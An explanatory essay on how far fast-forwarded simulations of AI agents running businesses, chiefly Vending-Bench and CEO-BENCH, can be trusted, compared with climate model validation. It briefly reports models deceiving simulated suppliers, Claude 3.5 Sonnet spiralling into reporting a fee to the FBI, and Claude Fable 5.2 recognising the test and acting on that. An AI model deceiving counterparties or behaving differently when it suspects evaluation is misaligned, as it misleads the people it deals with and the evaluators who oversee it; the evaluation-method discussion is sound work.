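# How to trust fast-forwarded simulations of long-horizon AI agent behaviour

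## What a fast-forwarded simulation is, and why climate models are a useful comparison

A fast-forwarded simulation is a test of an AI agent in which simulated time passes faster than real time. An agent here is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps, together with the software that runs it. Developers and outside testers put agents through simulated weeks, months or years in a few hours because they expect agents to take on work that lasts that long and want to know beforehand how it will go. But a simulated year may not be a good guide to a real one. Climate scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, since they also have to judge models of a future that nobody can observe yet.

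### A simulated year in the vending business

A good first example is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. The agent gets $500, a vending machine on a San Francisco street and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The opening instructions name the agent Charles Paxton, an employee of a firm called Vendings and Stuff, and state that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. The machine costs $2 a day. If the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run (one pass through the simulation) ends early.

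The agent works through tools, which are commands that the surrounding software carries out for it. It can search the internet for wholesalers, email them, move delivered goods from a storeroom to the machine, take notes and set itself reminders. The harness is the software that supplies the model with its prompts, tools and memory, and decides when to call it. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

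The agent deals only with the simulator, which consists of code and language models that stand in for the world. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers write in to demand refunds. Andon Labs added these problems after seeing what happened to its real vending machines, of which there were seven according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

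*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper on the first version of the test, gives the fullest explanation of how such a world works. When the agent wrote to a wholesaler, the simulator looked up real facts about that wholesaler, and GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, wrote the reply overnight. GPT-4o also invented a reference price, a base level of daily sales and a price elasticity for each product. The elasticity sets how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Once per simulated day, the code compared the agent's price with the reference price and scaled the base sales up or down. If that rule is linear, sales of a can with a reference price of $2, base sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5 would fall to seven a day at $2.40. The code then adjusted the figure for the weekday, the month, the weather and the range of products in the machine, and added random noise.

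The simulated clock, which gave the agent the date and time, moved only when the agent did something. Each use of a tool moved it forward by 5, 25 or 75 minutes or by five hours, depending on the tool, and one other tool skipped to the next morning. Most runs took five to ten real hours. Backlund and Petersson stopped each run after 2,000 messages, whatever the simulated date, so the number of simulated days varied. The longest-lasting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached day 222. They also measured net worth, including unsold stock. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218.

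Version 2 replaced both rules with a fixed year and a single score, the final bank balance. Andon Labs normally runs each model five times and publishes the average. Claude Opus 5 set a record of about $11,182 in the summer of 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which used six runs per model, lists GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol at $14,428 by late September. In mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000.

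Other research groups have built similar simulations. *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a vending business, lists tests set in online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket.

### What the evaluator wants to know

Evaluators use a simulated business to predict how the same agent would run a real one over a real year. They want to know whether it would still keep track of its orders in the tenth month, whether it would make money, and whether it would deceive its suppliers, as Andon Labs caught several models doing in the simulation. The length of time a prediction covers is its horizon. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which reported the summer record, cautioned that a simulated result does not prove how the model would behave in a live business system.

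A short real trial costs less than a long one, but it can miss failures that appear late. In the first version of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 102 simulated days before it stopped, about four fifths of the way through its run. An evaluator who watched it for only a month would usually have seen a working business. *AutoVend* also points out that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards.

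A trial lasting a full real year, however, produces a result too late. Claude Opus 5 held the record at the start of August 2026 and lost it before the end of September. A real trial of Opus 5 begun that August would finish in August 2027, long after a business owner has to decide whether to use the agent. Andon Labs fits a trend of $822 a month to the scores of successive record-holders, and at that pace the best score would rise by nearly $10,000 during the trial. Real trials are also hard to repeat, because five runs would need five shops, each with different customers. A simulated year costs $104 in fees to the model's provider with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

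### What a climate model does

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at one place and one moment. Climate is the distribution of those states for a given configuration of the whole system, including how often different temperatures and levels of wetness occur. A climate model represents selected parts of that system. The simplest kind, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science*, treats the Earth as a flat surface under a single layer of air and balances incoming radiation against outgoing radiation. Global models instead divide the atmosphere and ocean into cells, which were around 150 kilometres across in 2020, and calculate how heat, vapour and other quantities flow between neighbouring cells in time steps of about half an hour.

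A supercomputer needs weeks or months to simulate a century in this way. If it takes two months, the simulation runs about 600 times faster than real time. If o3-mini's 222 simulated days took the usual five to ten hours, the vending test ran between 500 and 1,100 times faster than real time, so the two kinds of simulation have similar speed-ups.

Some processes are too small for the grid to represent. A typical cloud is far smaller than a grid cell, so modellers estimate the net effect of clouds from the cell's temperature and humidity and feed it back into the calculation. This is called parameterisation, and processes smaller than a grid cell are among the main sources of uncertainty in climate models. The vending test uses GPT-4o's three numbers per product in a similar way, instead of simulating thousands of individual shoppers.

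The concept of a forcing also carries over from climate modelling. A forcing is an outside influence that drives the system and that the modeller supplies instead of having the model calculate it. Climate forcings include greenhouse gas concentrations, aerosols and incoming solar energy. For a vending agent, they would include the weather, the season and the number of people who walk past.

What counts as part of a system and what counts as an external condition is partly a matter of choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no generally accepted way to draw this line, and that climate studies treat glaciers and living things sometimes as part of the system and sometimes as external conditions, depending on the research question. Evaluators of agents face the same choice. They can treat the weather as an external condition because nothing the agent does will change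 it. A supplier's price is harder to classify because it depends partly on how well the agent bargains, so treating it as fixed would leave out part of the behaviour under test.

Internal variability is change that occurs without any change in the forcing. Temperature and rainfall would vary from year to year even if sunlight and greenhouse gases stayed constant, because storms and ocean currents fluctuate by themselves. An agent's results also vary between runs with identical settings. Over five such runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. A single run, like a single season's weather, may therefore not show what is typical.

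Lastly, climate scientists distinguish a forecast, which is a statement about what will happen, from a projection, which is a statement about what will happen if influences on the climate follow a certain path. For example, a projection might give roughly how much the world will warm if greenhouse gases follow a given path. Statements about the late twenty-first century are mostly projections, because emissions depend on political and economic choices that physical models don't calculate. If emissions take another path, that doesn't make the projection wrong, because its condition was never met. Turning a projection into a forecast requires a claim about which path the world will take.

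A score on Vending-Bench 2 is a projection in this sense. Claude Opus 5 ends the year with about $11,182 if suppliers cheat about as often as the simulation assumes and customers respond to prices in roughly the way it assumes. The owner of a real vending machine wants a forecast, which requires finding out how that machine's suppliers and customers behave. Running the same simulation more times would not provide that information.

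### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Fast-forwarded simulations and climate models are alike mainly because people have to act on their long-range predictions before anyone can check them. Governments set emissions policy decades before they can see the results, and companies deploy an agent months before they can see how it turns out. Climate scientists have therefore developed other ways to judge a model, such as testing it against past climate records or comparing it with other models. Philosophers of science have debated at length how much each of these methods can establish.

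The comparison with climate models is limited because an evaluator can watch a vending agent for a year, but nobody can yet observe the climate of 2100. Predictions about agents could therefore build up a record of successes and failures much faster than climate projections can. However, each entry in the record would concern a model that its developer has since replaced, so an evaluator would still need a reason to think that the newer model resembles the older one in the relevant respect.

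The main difference is that a climate simulation represents the entire system with equations, including the ocean, ice and atmosphere, while Vending-Bench 2 simulates only the agent's world. The agent that writes to the simulated wholesalers is GPT-6 Astra itself, the same model that customers can pay to use. Engineers do something similar in hardware-in-the-loop testing, where they connect a real engine controller to a simulated engine.

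Evaluators of agents have one advantage over climate scientists. They can run the language model itself, so they don't need a theory of how it makes decisions, and this removes a whole class of modelling error. But an agent also includes its harness, the software around the model, and the advantage lasts only as long as the harness stays the same. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, working memories of different sizes, the versions with more memory did worse. A company that runs a model from the leaderboard in its own software is using a different agent from the one that was scored.

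In another respect, the evaluator is worse off than a climate modeller. A global climate model has a core of equations for physical flows, and parameterisation fills the gaps between them. The vending simulation instead bases its customers' behaviour on a language model's guesses about elasticity, and there is no established law of vending machine demand to correct a bad guess.

Although the agent in the test is real, its behaviour over the simulated year depends on the simulator as well. Each message the agent sends goes to the simulator, the simulator's answer shapes the next message, and this happens thousands of times in a run. For example, a simulated supplier who is too generous in the first week leaves the agent with more stock in the second and more cash in the third.

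In the most common breakdown in the original test, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived and tried to stock the machine. The simulator often delivered later in the day, so the attempt failed. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then looked for a support team that did not exist, declared the business closed, and finally reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The tendency to spiral came from the model, but a delivery rule in the code triggered it. It could continue because the agent had no one to call, whereas in a real company a colleague might have quickly cleared up the mistake.

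Backlund and Petersson also changed the simulated world while keeping the agent the same. With a daily fee of $5, every run of GPT-4o mini ended before day 100. With no fee, sales did not improve, because the agent got stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. A researcher who saw only one of these settings would have judged GPT-4o mini's staying power differently from one who saw only the other.

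Comparisons between models in the same simulator could hold even if the dollar amounts do not, but only if the simulator affects every agent alike. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the original paper and took a supplier's closure for a trap. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and bargained weakly, and it paid 40 per cent more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to an unwillingness to take risks. Even so, some of the gap between twelfth place and first may reflect how Fable 5.2 reacted to this particular simulation, and the models might have ranked differently with real wholesalers.

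## Stating what the simulation is to be trusted for

Whether a simulation is valid depends on what its score will be used for. A vending simulation might rank two models correctly but overstate both their profits by 50%. That would be good enough for an owner choosing between the models, but not for a bank lending against the profits. The evaluator's first job is therefore to state a specific claim about the simulation that evidence could show to be false.

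### Why nobody can verify a model of an open system

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, made the classic case against calling such models valid. Their examples came from groundwater and geochemistry, where regulators wanted assurance about proposed nuclear waste sites. Verifying a model means showing that it is true, which they argue is possible only in a closed system, where every component is known to be correct. Unlike a mathematical proof, a groundwater model is open, because geologists measure the rock at a limited number of points and must estimate the rest, and the measurements rest on assumptions.

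If an open model disagrees with observations, something in it is wrong, though modellers often can't tell which part. Agreement doesn't prove the model correct, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out unnoticed.

The same could happen in a simulated shop. Suppose a real vending machine sells ten cans a day at $2 each and the owner pays $1.10 per can, which leaves a profit of $9 a day. A simulator that assumes 15 sales a day and a wholesale price of $1.40 also gives $9. But if a better agent then bargains 40 cents off the wholesale price, the simulated profit rises to $15 a day and the real profit only to $13.

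Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared models with what happened later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, and in several cases the modellers had fitted them to records too short to cover the natural range of conditions.

On this account, observations can confirm a model, which means making it more probable without proving it. Confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful tests. Oreskes and colleagues expected the same limits to apply to many economic and artificial intelligence models. In the vending test, a programmer can verify that the code deducts $2 a day, but not that real customers respond to prices as GPT-4o estimated.

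### Adequacy for a purpose

In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that a match with observations can at most confirm a hypothesis about a model's adequacy for a particular purpose. She thinks "confirming the model" is the wrong goal, since the model as a whole is usually known from the start to be false because its builders deliberately simplified it.

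Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, adds the practical reason that people who believe the data have confirmed a model may go on to trust its other results, including ones that its simplifications have made unreliable. Parker (2017), in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, recommends the same change of target to prevent what she calls "confidence creep".

She distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in one instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. A forecasting model that correctly predicts one heatwave is adequate in that instance, even if it misses most others. Evaluators of agents usually need the second kind, because one correct prediction about one shop could be luck.

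A type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as the goal and the part of the world that the model represents. Parker gives examples of how the user, the method or the circumstances can cause failure. A physical model may be so sensitive that vibrations in the room disrupt it. An accurate set of equations may be too complicated for its users to draw an explanation from. A simplification in a model may amplify the errors from a particular method of estimating the starting data, in which case the model could succeed with a different method.

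For Vending-Bench 2, the method includes the harness, the number of runs and how they are averaged. The circumstances include the model version and the available suppliers. A researcher who compares models in Andon Labs' harness is therefore using the score differently from a shop owner who runs the winning model in other software, and evidence that supports the first use may not support the second.

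The same error can also matter for one purpose but not another. *How well must climate models agree with observations?* (Notz, 2015) gives the example of a model with far too much Arctic sea ice in a particular June. The model is probably inadequate for judging whether ships can use the Northern Sea Route that July, but the mismatch may be irrelevant to whether it can simulate the long-term evolution of the climate. Scientists applied this principle to a recent generation of climate models, some of which warmed unusually strongly. As *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes, they gave some models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

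Parker's approach also affects how evaluators gather evidence. Sometimes they can reject a model just from how it is built. A climate model without internal ocean dynamics, for example, can't show how those dynamics will change. They can also test components separately, or test the whole model directly on a sample of the uses they care about. Where direct tests are impossible, they can test it on similar cases, but then they have to judge how much the differences matter. A model of radioactive fallout that works over simple terrain may fail near a reactor in the hills. Similarly, a month in a real shop directly tests a claim about one month but only indirectly tests a claim about a year.

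### Objections from two sides

In *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, Lloyd (2010) thinks that critics such as Parker underrate climate models. She accuses Parker of treating confirmation as all or nothing and of focusing on tasks the models do poorly, such as regional prediction. She thinks the models have gained support in several ways.

One kind of evidence is that the models fit observations, including some that modellers could not have tuned for. Models reproduced changes in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere, although nobody had used that information to build them. The successes are also varied, and include rainfall, winds, ocean temperatures, monsoons and features of the climate 6,000 and 21,000 years ago. Lloyd cites a proof by the philosopher Branden Fitelson that two independent pieces of confirming evidence together support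 a hypothesis more strongly than either does alone. Finally, researchers have checked parts of the models separately, for instance by measuring water vapour with ground instruments and satellites.

Lloyd and Parker disagree less than this suggests. Lloyd says she uses "confirming a model" as shorthand for confirming that it resembles the real system in stated respects and degrees. The two differ mainly over how far success in one respect should raise confidence in another. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker (2020), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, accept that a wide range of successes is evidence that the equations roughly capture the physical processes, at least on some scales. But they warn that a new purpose may depend on other processes or on finer detail.

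Checking a variety of variables helps in judging a climate model because the variables depend on one another, so it is hard to adjust one without disturbing the rest. The parts of a simulated shop depend less on one another. In the original vending test, a pricing formula produced the sales and a language model wrote the suppliers' emails. Realistic sales figures would therefore be almost no evidence that the suppliers bargain realistically, and an evaluator would have to test the two separately.

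Joel Katzav objects to adequacy for purpose as a standard for climate models because often no one can establish that a model meets it. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav (2025) restates his 2014 argument that scientists need a quantitative understanding of the climate to learn what a model's past successes imply for its uncertain predictions, and that they get this understanding mainly from the models themselves.

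Katzav illustrates this with the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. Models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if modellers added roughly ten times as much fresh water as had caused past collapses, according to the best estimates. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this flaw would affect the models' predictions, and their success in simulating twentieth-century temperatures didn't help provide one. Katzav concludes that scientists should typically use the models to identify real possibilities, without assigning them probabilities.

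Parker replies that showing what could happen is itself a purpose for which a model may be adequate. Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that all models distort something, and we can still learn about the actual world from many of them. Climate models from the 1970s onward, for example, have predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well. He wants scientists to decide case by case. Katzav answers that his complaint was about the lack of any reliable way to work out what the known flaws imply, not about simplification as such.

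Katzav's circle is easier to break for agents, at least over short periods, because an evaluator can compare a simulated month with a real one. The circle returns when the evaluator simulates a whole year with a new model, because they need to know how an error in the first month grows by the twelfth and may have only the simulation to calculate this with. Claims about possibility are still useful in that case. If an agent lies to a simulated supplier even once, its owner knows that it can lie when it receives such messages, but still has to find out how often real suppliers send them.

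### Three grounds for confidence

Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, distinguish three grounds for judging a model adequate for long-term projections: fit with data, agreement with other models, and support from background knowledge. They hold that each can contribute to an argument for adequacy, but that even all three together can't guarantee it. How to combine them is unsettled. Parker discusses a team that judged a model of the Rhine delta adequate for comparing water policies up to 2100. The team listed the checks the model had passed but didn't explain why those were enough.

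For a simulated shop, the first ground might be a match with real sales records, and the second might be agreement between simulators built by different teams, although Parker has questioned how much agreement proves when models share flaws. The third ground, an understanding of the underlying processes, is the hardest to carry over. Forecasters can measure the skill of weather models by checking them repeatedly, but Knutti and colleagues (2017) point out that confidence in climate projections has to come from understanding the processes. Much of that understanding consists of physical laws, which still constrain a model in conditions nobody has observed, because energy and mass will be conserved in 2100 whatever the level of carbon dioxide.

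Accounting identities are the nearest equivalent in a shop. The closing bank balance equals the opening balance plus receipts minus payments, and the closing stock equals the opening stock plus deliveries minus sales and losses. These identities hold in every shop and over any horizon, and checking them would catch a simulator that sold goods the shop had never received. But they don't determine how much customers buy, so a bankrupt shop and one that ends the year with $16,000 both satisfy them.

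The simulator's coded rules are weaker support, because they may not hold outside the simulation. A real contract could also set a fixed daily fee, but real deliveries don't follow a programmer's rules. Economic theory also predicts that higher prices usually reduce sales, but not by how much.

Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a language model performs, but they can't derive from it how an agent will treat a supplier in the tenth month. The harness does impose one firm limit. An agent can't act on the details of an old order once they have dropped out of its working memory, unless its notes or tools can supply them. This limit can explain why an agent loses track of its orders, but it isn't enough to predict what the agent will do next.

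Simulated people are the least supported by background knowledge. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared real and simulated customers in short retail conversations. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. Testing with them underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

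Measurement can partly replace the missing laws. Lloyd rejects the idea that every part of a climate model must follow from higher theory, and she considers cloud formulas based on observations well supported. Evaluators could likewise measure how often real deliveries arrive late, or how sales respond to prices, and put those figures into the simulator. But unlike a conservation law, a measured figure may stop holding when the shop moves to another street or the season changes.

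### Four claims about one shop

Suppose a shop owner wants an agent to handle ordering and pricing for a year, and has run agents A and B through the same simulated shop. The owner could make at least four claims from the results. Each should name the model version, harness and kind of shop it covers. The figures below are only examples, and the owner should set the tolerances based on what a mistake would cost.

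| Claim | Quantity | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| A earns more than B | Difference between their average bank balances after 365 days | Wrong order acceptable only if the real difference is under $1,000 |
| A deceives suppliers in a fifth of negotiations | Share of negotiations in which A states something that its own records contradict | 5 percentage points |
| A first breaks down around day 100 | Median first day of a full week without sales | 30 days |
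| A never does serious harm | Chance per shop per year of any event on a written list, such as fraud or selling unsafe food | True chance no higher than 1 in 1,000 |

The claim about which agent earns more can still hold if the simulation's errors affect both agents equally. The owner needs enough runs to tell the agents' average earnings apart, and should check that the same agent still comes out ahead when customers are more sensitive to prices or suppliers are less honest. A short real trial of both agents could reveal some of the errors that affect only one of them.

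The claim about deception depends on the simulated suppliers resembling real ones, because an agent may lie more often to a supplier who bargains hard. People also have to agree on what counts as a lie. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on agent evaluation reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. He proposes a minimum of 0.70 for safety scoring, and 0.80 where the score decides whether to deploy, on one such measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The owner could then check the emails from a real trial. If the agent lies in about a fifth of negotiations, estimating that share to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 negotiations, or more if many are with the same supplier.

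A breakdown date depends heavily on how breakdown is defined and on chance. Notz describes a similar problem with the first ice-free Arctic summer, which he defines as the first year in which September sea ice covers less than a million square kilometres. Under one scenario, the simulated dates ranged from 2005 to after 2100, and repeated runs of a single model typically differed by around 20 years. Demanding a date accurate to within five years from such a model would make no sense. The owner should likewise look at the spread between runs before choosing 30 days as the tolerance, and should count the runs that never break down, since leaving them out would make the median too early. The simulation also has to reproduce the events that trigger breakdowns, such as late deliveries, about as often as they really happen. A one-month trial can check how often deliveries are late, but it can't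 directly test a prediction about day 100.

No number of clean runs can prove that an agent never does serious harm, so the table replaces "never" with a maximum chance. If the true chance of harm were 45 per cent a year, five simulated years would all pass without harm about one time in twenty. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 with the same one-in-twenty risk of error, the owner would need about 3,000 independent runs without harm, costing around $312,000 at GPT-6 Sol's price of $104 a run. Those runs would test only for harms that the simulator makes possible. If no simulated customer is a child, for example, the owner learns nothing about whether the agent would sell alcohol to one. A single harmful run, however, is enough to show that the agent can do harm in the situation that the simulator presented.

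## Checking what speeding up time leaves out

After stating a claim about a whole year, an evaluator needs to check how the test fits that year into a few hours. Every method leaves something out, and the omission can make the claim wrong even if the simulated customers and suppliers are realistic.

### Ways of compressing time

Some simulations stop the clock while the agent works. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), the clock advances only when the agent chooses to wait, so nothing can happen while it is thinking. The original vending test instead moved the clock by a set amount each time the agent used a tool. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a simulated workplace, also counts the time the agent spends thinking. At 30 seconds a turn, 200 turns of thinking take 100 simulated minutes. In the vending test, 200 uses of a 25-minute tool would take about three and a half days. A real agent can send an email in seconds,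 so the vending clock allows it far fewer actions per day than it could really take. Neither kind of clock handles events that happen while the agent is working. For example, *CoworkerBench* can't represent a live meeting, or colleagues who talk among themselves without the agent.

Another way to speed up time is to skip the periods in which nothing happens. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes test software from Apple whose clock runs in real time while the agent is busy, then jumps to the next scheduled event. Tools therefore take as long as they would in real use, but how busy the agent is limits the speed-up. If the agent works for one hour a day, the test can run at most 24 times faster than real time, so a simulated year takes at least 15 days.

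Skipping the night can also skip the jobs an agent's software runs overnight, such as sorting and condensing stored memories. Jung and colleagues put these jobs on the timeline because earlier tests had scheduled only the tests' own events. Over 30 simulated workdays, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 40 per cent of its tasks without a memory system and 70 per cent with one called Mem0. A simulator that leaves out memory software may be testing an agent that retains less than the one the owner would deploy.

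Simulators also save time by having other parties answer at once or after a fixed delay. The vending suppliers reply overnight, whereas a real wholesaler might take a week, or might not reply unless the agent remembers to follow up. An evaluator can also save time by simulating a shorter period.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clock stops while the agent works | All the agent's decisions and accumulated memory | Interruptions, and the cost of being slow |
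| Clock moves a long way with each action | Seasons and due dates | Many of the decisions and memories of a real year |
| Clock skips idle periods | All decisions, and the real duration of each tool | Overnight jobs and chance events, unless someone schedules them |
| Other parties answer at once | The number and content of exchanges | Waiting, chasing, and people who change their minds |
| Shorter horizon | The normal pace of work | Late failures, slow consequences and most of the memory |

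Some changes take months, however busy the agent is. During a real year, the developer may replace the model, a wholesaler may redesign its website, and regular customers may discover that they can talk the agent into discounts. A designer can write such changes into a simulation, but must then decide how quickly the customers learn.

### Counting messages per day

A simple check is to compare how much the agent does per day in the simulation and in the real shop. Andon Labs reports 3,000 to 6,000 messages for a simulated year, or about 8 to 16 a day. A real shop can easily be busier. Customers at the company's real vending machines can request new products and place custom orders through the chat service Slack. An agent that handled 100 messages a day would reach 6,000 in two months.

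The difference matters for predicting when an agent will break down. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke down on average around day 102, after roughly 1,600 messages. If the number of messages causes the breakdown, the same agent would break down around day 16 in a shop with 100 messages a day. If the cause is something that happens on certain dates, such as a late monthly delivery, it might still break down around day 100. The simulation alone can't separate the two explanations, because messages and days increase together in it.

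The owner can get the real figure from the log of a short trial. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office, lasted about a month. At the simulation's pace, a trial of that length would produce about 250 to 500 messages. If a real trial produces 3,000, the simulated year contains only one or two months' worth of the agent's work. The owner should then add more customer messages or make a more modest claim.

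### Accelerated forcing in simulations of past climates

Climate scientists have tested what happens when they speed up one part of a simulation. Over thousands of years, slow shifts in the Earth's orbit and tilt change how much sunlight each latitude gets in each season. Simulating such long periods with a full climate model took a lot of computing time, so Lorenz and Lohmann (2004), in *Acceleration technique for Milankovitch type forcing in a coupled atmosphere-ocean circulation model*, sped up the orbital changes by a factor of 10 or 100 and left the rest of the model at its normal speed. The last 7,000 years of orbital change then took 700 or 70 simulated years, which cut the computing time from about 21,000 processor-hours to 2,100 or 210.

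The method assumes that the orbit changes over millennia, while the air and the upper ocean adjust within months or a few years and so can keep up. It also assumes that slow changes in the ocean's circulation had little effect on surface temperatures during the period.

Lorenz and Lohmann ran the model six times at the higher speed and twice at the lower one. At both speeds, summers in the northern mid-latitudes cooled by about 1.4°C and tropical winters warmed by about 0.4°C. In places where the temperature trend stood out from the noise, the maps of trends at the two speeds had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical patterns. The largest disagreements were near the edge of the sea ice around Antarctica and in small parts of the northern North Atlantic. Lorenz and Lohmann took the overall similarity as support for the method, but they had no run of the full 7,000 years at normal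 speed to compare with.

In *Transient simulations of the present and the last interglacial climate* (2016), Varma, Prange and Schulz made that comparison with a different climate model. They simulated 7,000 years of the present warm period and 10,000 years of the previous one, both at normal speed and with the orbital forcing accelerated tenfold. At low latitudes, surface temperature, rainfall and wind were almost the same at both speeds.

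The accelerated run understated temperature changes in the deep ocean. At a depth of about 1,900 metres, the temperature changed by around 0.3°C during the previous warm period at normal speed, but by only 0.06°C in the accelerated run. In the present warm period, the deep ocean cooled by about 0.4°C early on at normal speed, but cooled less and much later in the accelerated run. These errors reached the surface in the Southern Ocean and the Nordic Seas, where surface and deep water mix, and sea ice amplified them. Varma and colleagues advise against acceleration, or at least urge special care, in studies of climate outside the tropics.

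They also found that the starting state mattered more in accelerated runs. The deep ocean takes 1,000 years or longer to adjust, but the accelerated runs lasted only 700 and 1,000 simulated years, so any error in the ocean's initial temperature could affect the whole run.

### Why slow processes suffer most

A simple equation shows why the deep ocean went wrong. Suppose a quantity *x* moves towards a level *F* set by the forcing, and its response time is τ:

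d*x*/d*t* = (*F* − *x*) / τ

If the forcing runs *a* times faster but the quantity still responds at its original speed, the quantity behaves relative to the forcing as if its response time were *a*τ. With tenfold acceleration, a component that needs 1,000 years to respond acts like one that needs 10,000.

Suppose the forcing changes steadily over 10,000 years. A component with a response time of three years completes more than 99 per cent of the change with or without tenfold acceleration. One with a response time of 1,000 years completes about 90 per cent at normal speed but only 37 per cent in the accelerated run. The ocean is more complicated than this equation, but its accelerated response was also too small and too late. Acceleration generally does little harm when *a*τ is much shorter than the time over which the forcing changes, so it most distorts processes with long response times.

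In a simulated shop, the agent's learning can lag as the deep ocean does, because it depends on the number of messages, while the seasons follow the date. Suppose an agent needs 300 messages to work out which drinks sell in summer. At 100 messages a day this would take three days, but at 8 a day it would take more than five weeks, and much of the summer would be over. A simulation with few messages per day could make the agent look slow to adapt. It could also make the agent look more reliable than it is, if a busier shop would fill its memory with old orders and confuse it.

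The shop's starting state needs the same attention as the ocean's. Vending-Bench 2 begins with a new business that has no regular customers and no history with its suppliers. An owner who wants to hand an established shop to an agent should start the simulation with that shop's stock, records and unfinished orders. Otherwise, slow processes such as winning customers' trust could distort much of the result.

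### Running one scenario at several speeds

Evaluators can adapt a test from the climate experiments by simulating the same year with the same agent, demand and deliveries, but varying how much simulated time passes with each action. The agent might have 8 turns a day in one set of runs and 16, 32 and 64 in others, up to the pace of the real shop. If the results stop changing as the pace approaches the real one, the compression probably has little effect on the claim. If they keep changing, the evaluator should not rely on the runs with fewer turns a day.

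This costs more. If fees rise in proportion to the number of messages, a year with four times as many would cost about $416 with GPT-6 Sol instead of $104. The evaluator also has to repeat each version several times. Jung and colleagues used a similar comparison to check their own software. They ran 50 scenarios seven times each on three versions of the test software, for 1,050 runs in all. For a given scenario, a run on SCLATE and a run on the original software disagreed about as often as two runs on the same software. But skipping idle time made their scenarios run at most 4.3 times as fast, so the result is little evidence about a test that runs hundreds of times faster than real time.

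At least one version should run at the real pace, even if only for a month, because two fast versions can agree and still be wrong. Lorenz and Lohmann found broadly similar surface trends at speed-up factors of 10 and 100, but Varma and colleagues later showed that a factor of 10 can seriously distort the deep ocean. The comparison should also include things that change slowly, such as the number of returning customers and the accuracy of the agent's notes, because these may go wrong while the bank balance looks right.

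Evaluators could also change the speed partway through a run. When Lorenz and Lohmann cut the speed-up from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, the northern summer temperature showed no remarkable change. If an agent's behaviour changed suddenly at such a switch, that would be a clear warning. Seeing no sudden change would be weaker evidence that the speed-up doesn't distort behaviour, because slow quantities drift instead of jumping.

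Running a simulator at a different speed can't reveal the effect of a process it lacks. For example, if the simulator doesn't model customers' memory of bad service, slowing it down won't show how that memory affects their behaviour.

### What a shorter horizon hides

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is the clearest AI example of a shortened horizon. Its agents run a fictional software company, NovaMind, for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, and its score is the cash left at the end. It can take any number of turns in each simulated week, so the clock stops while it works.

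Chen and colleagues built several slow processes into the company's world. Research takes days or weeks, customers pay on billing dates, and a bad reputation spreads between related groups of customers. At the start of each week, the harness clears the record of the agent's actions and keeps only the agent's instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. The agent therefore has to write down in that file whatever it will need later.

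Each of the 16 models ran three times. Only three models finished above $1 million in any run. Their best results were $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5, $11.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.4 million for Claude Opus 4.8. A simple program with fixed rules made $15.8 million.

Chen and colleagues then cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. No model they tested ended with more cash than it started with. An early loss doesn't mean a company will fail, because it pays for advertising and research before new customers bring in money. A 50-day test can also miss later failures. In the full simulation, two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs went bankrupt around day 190. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

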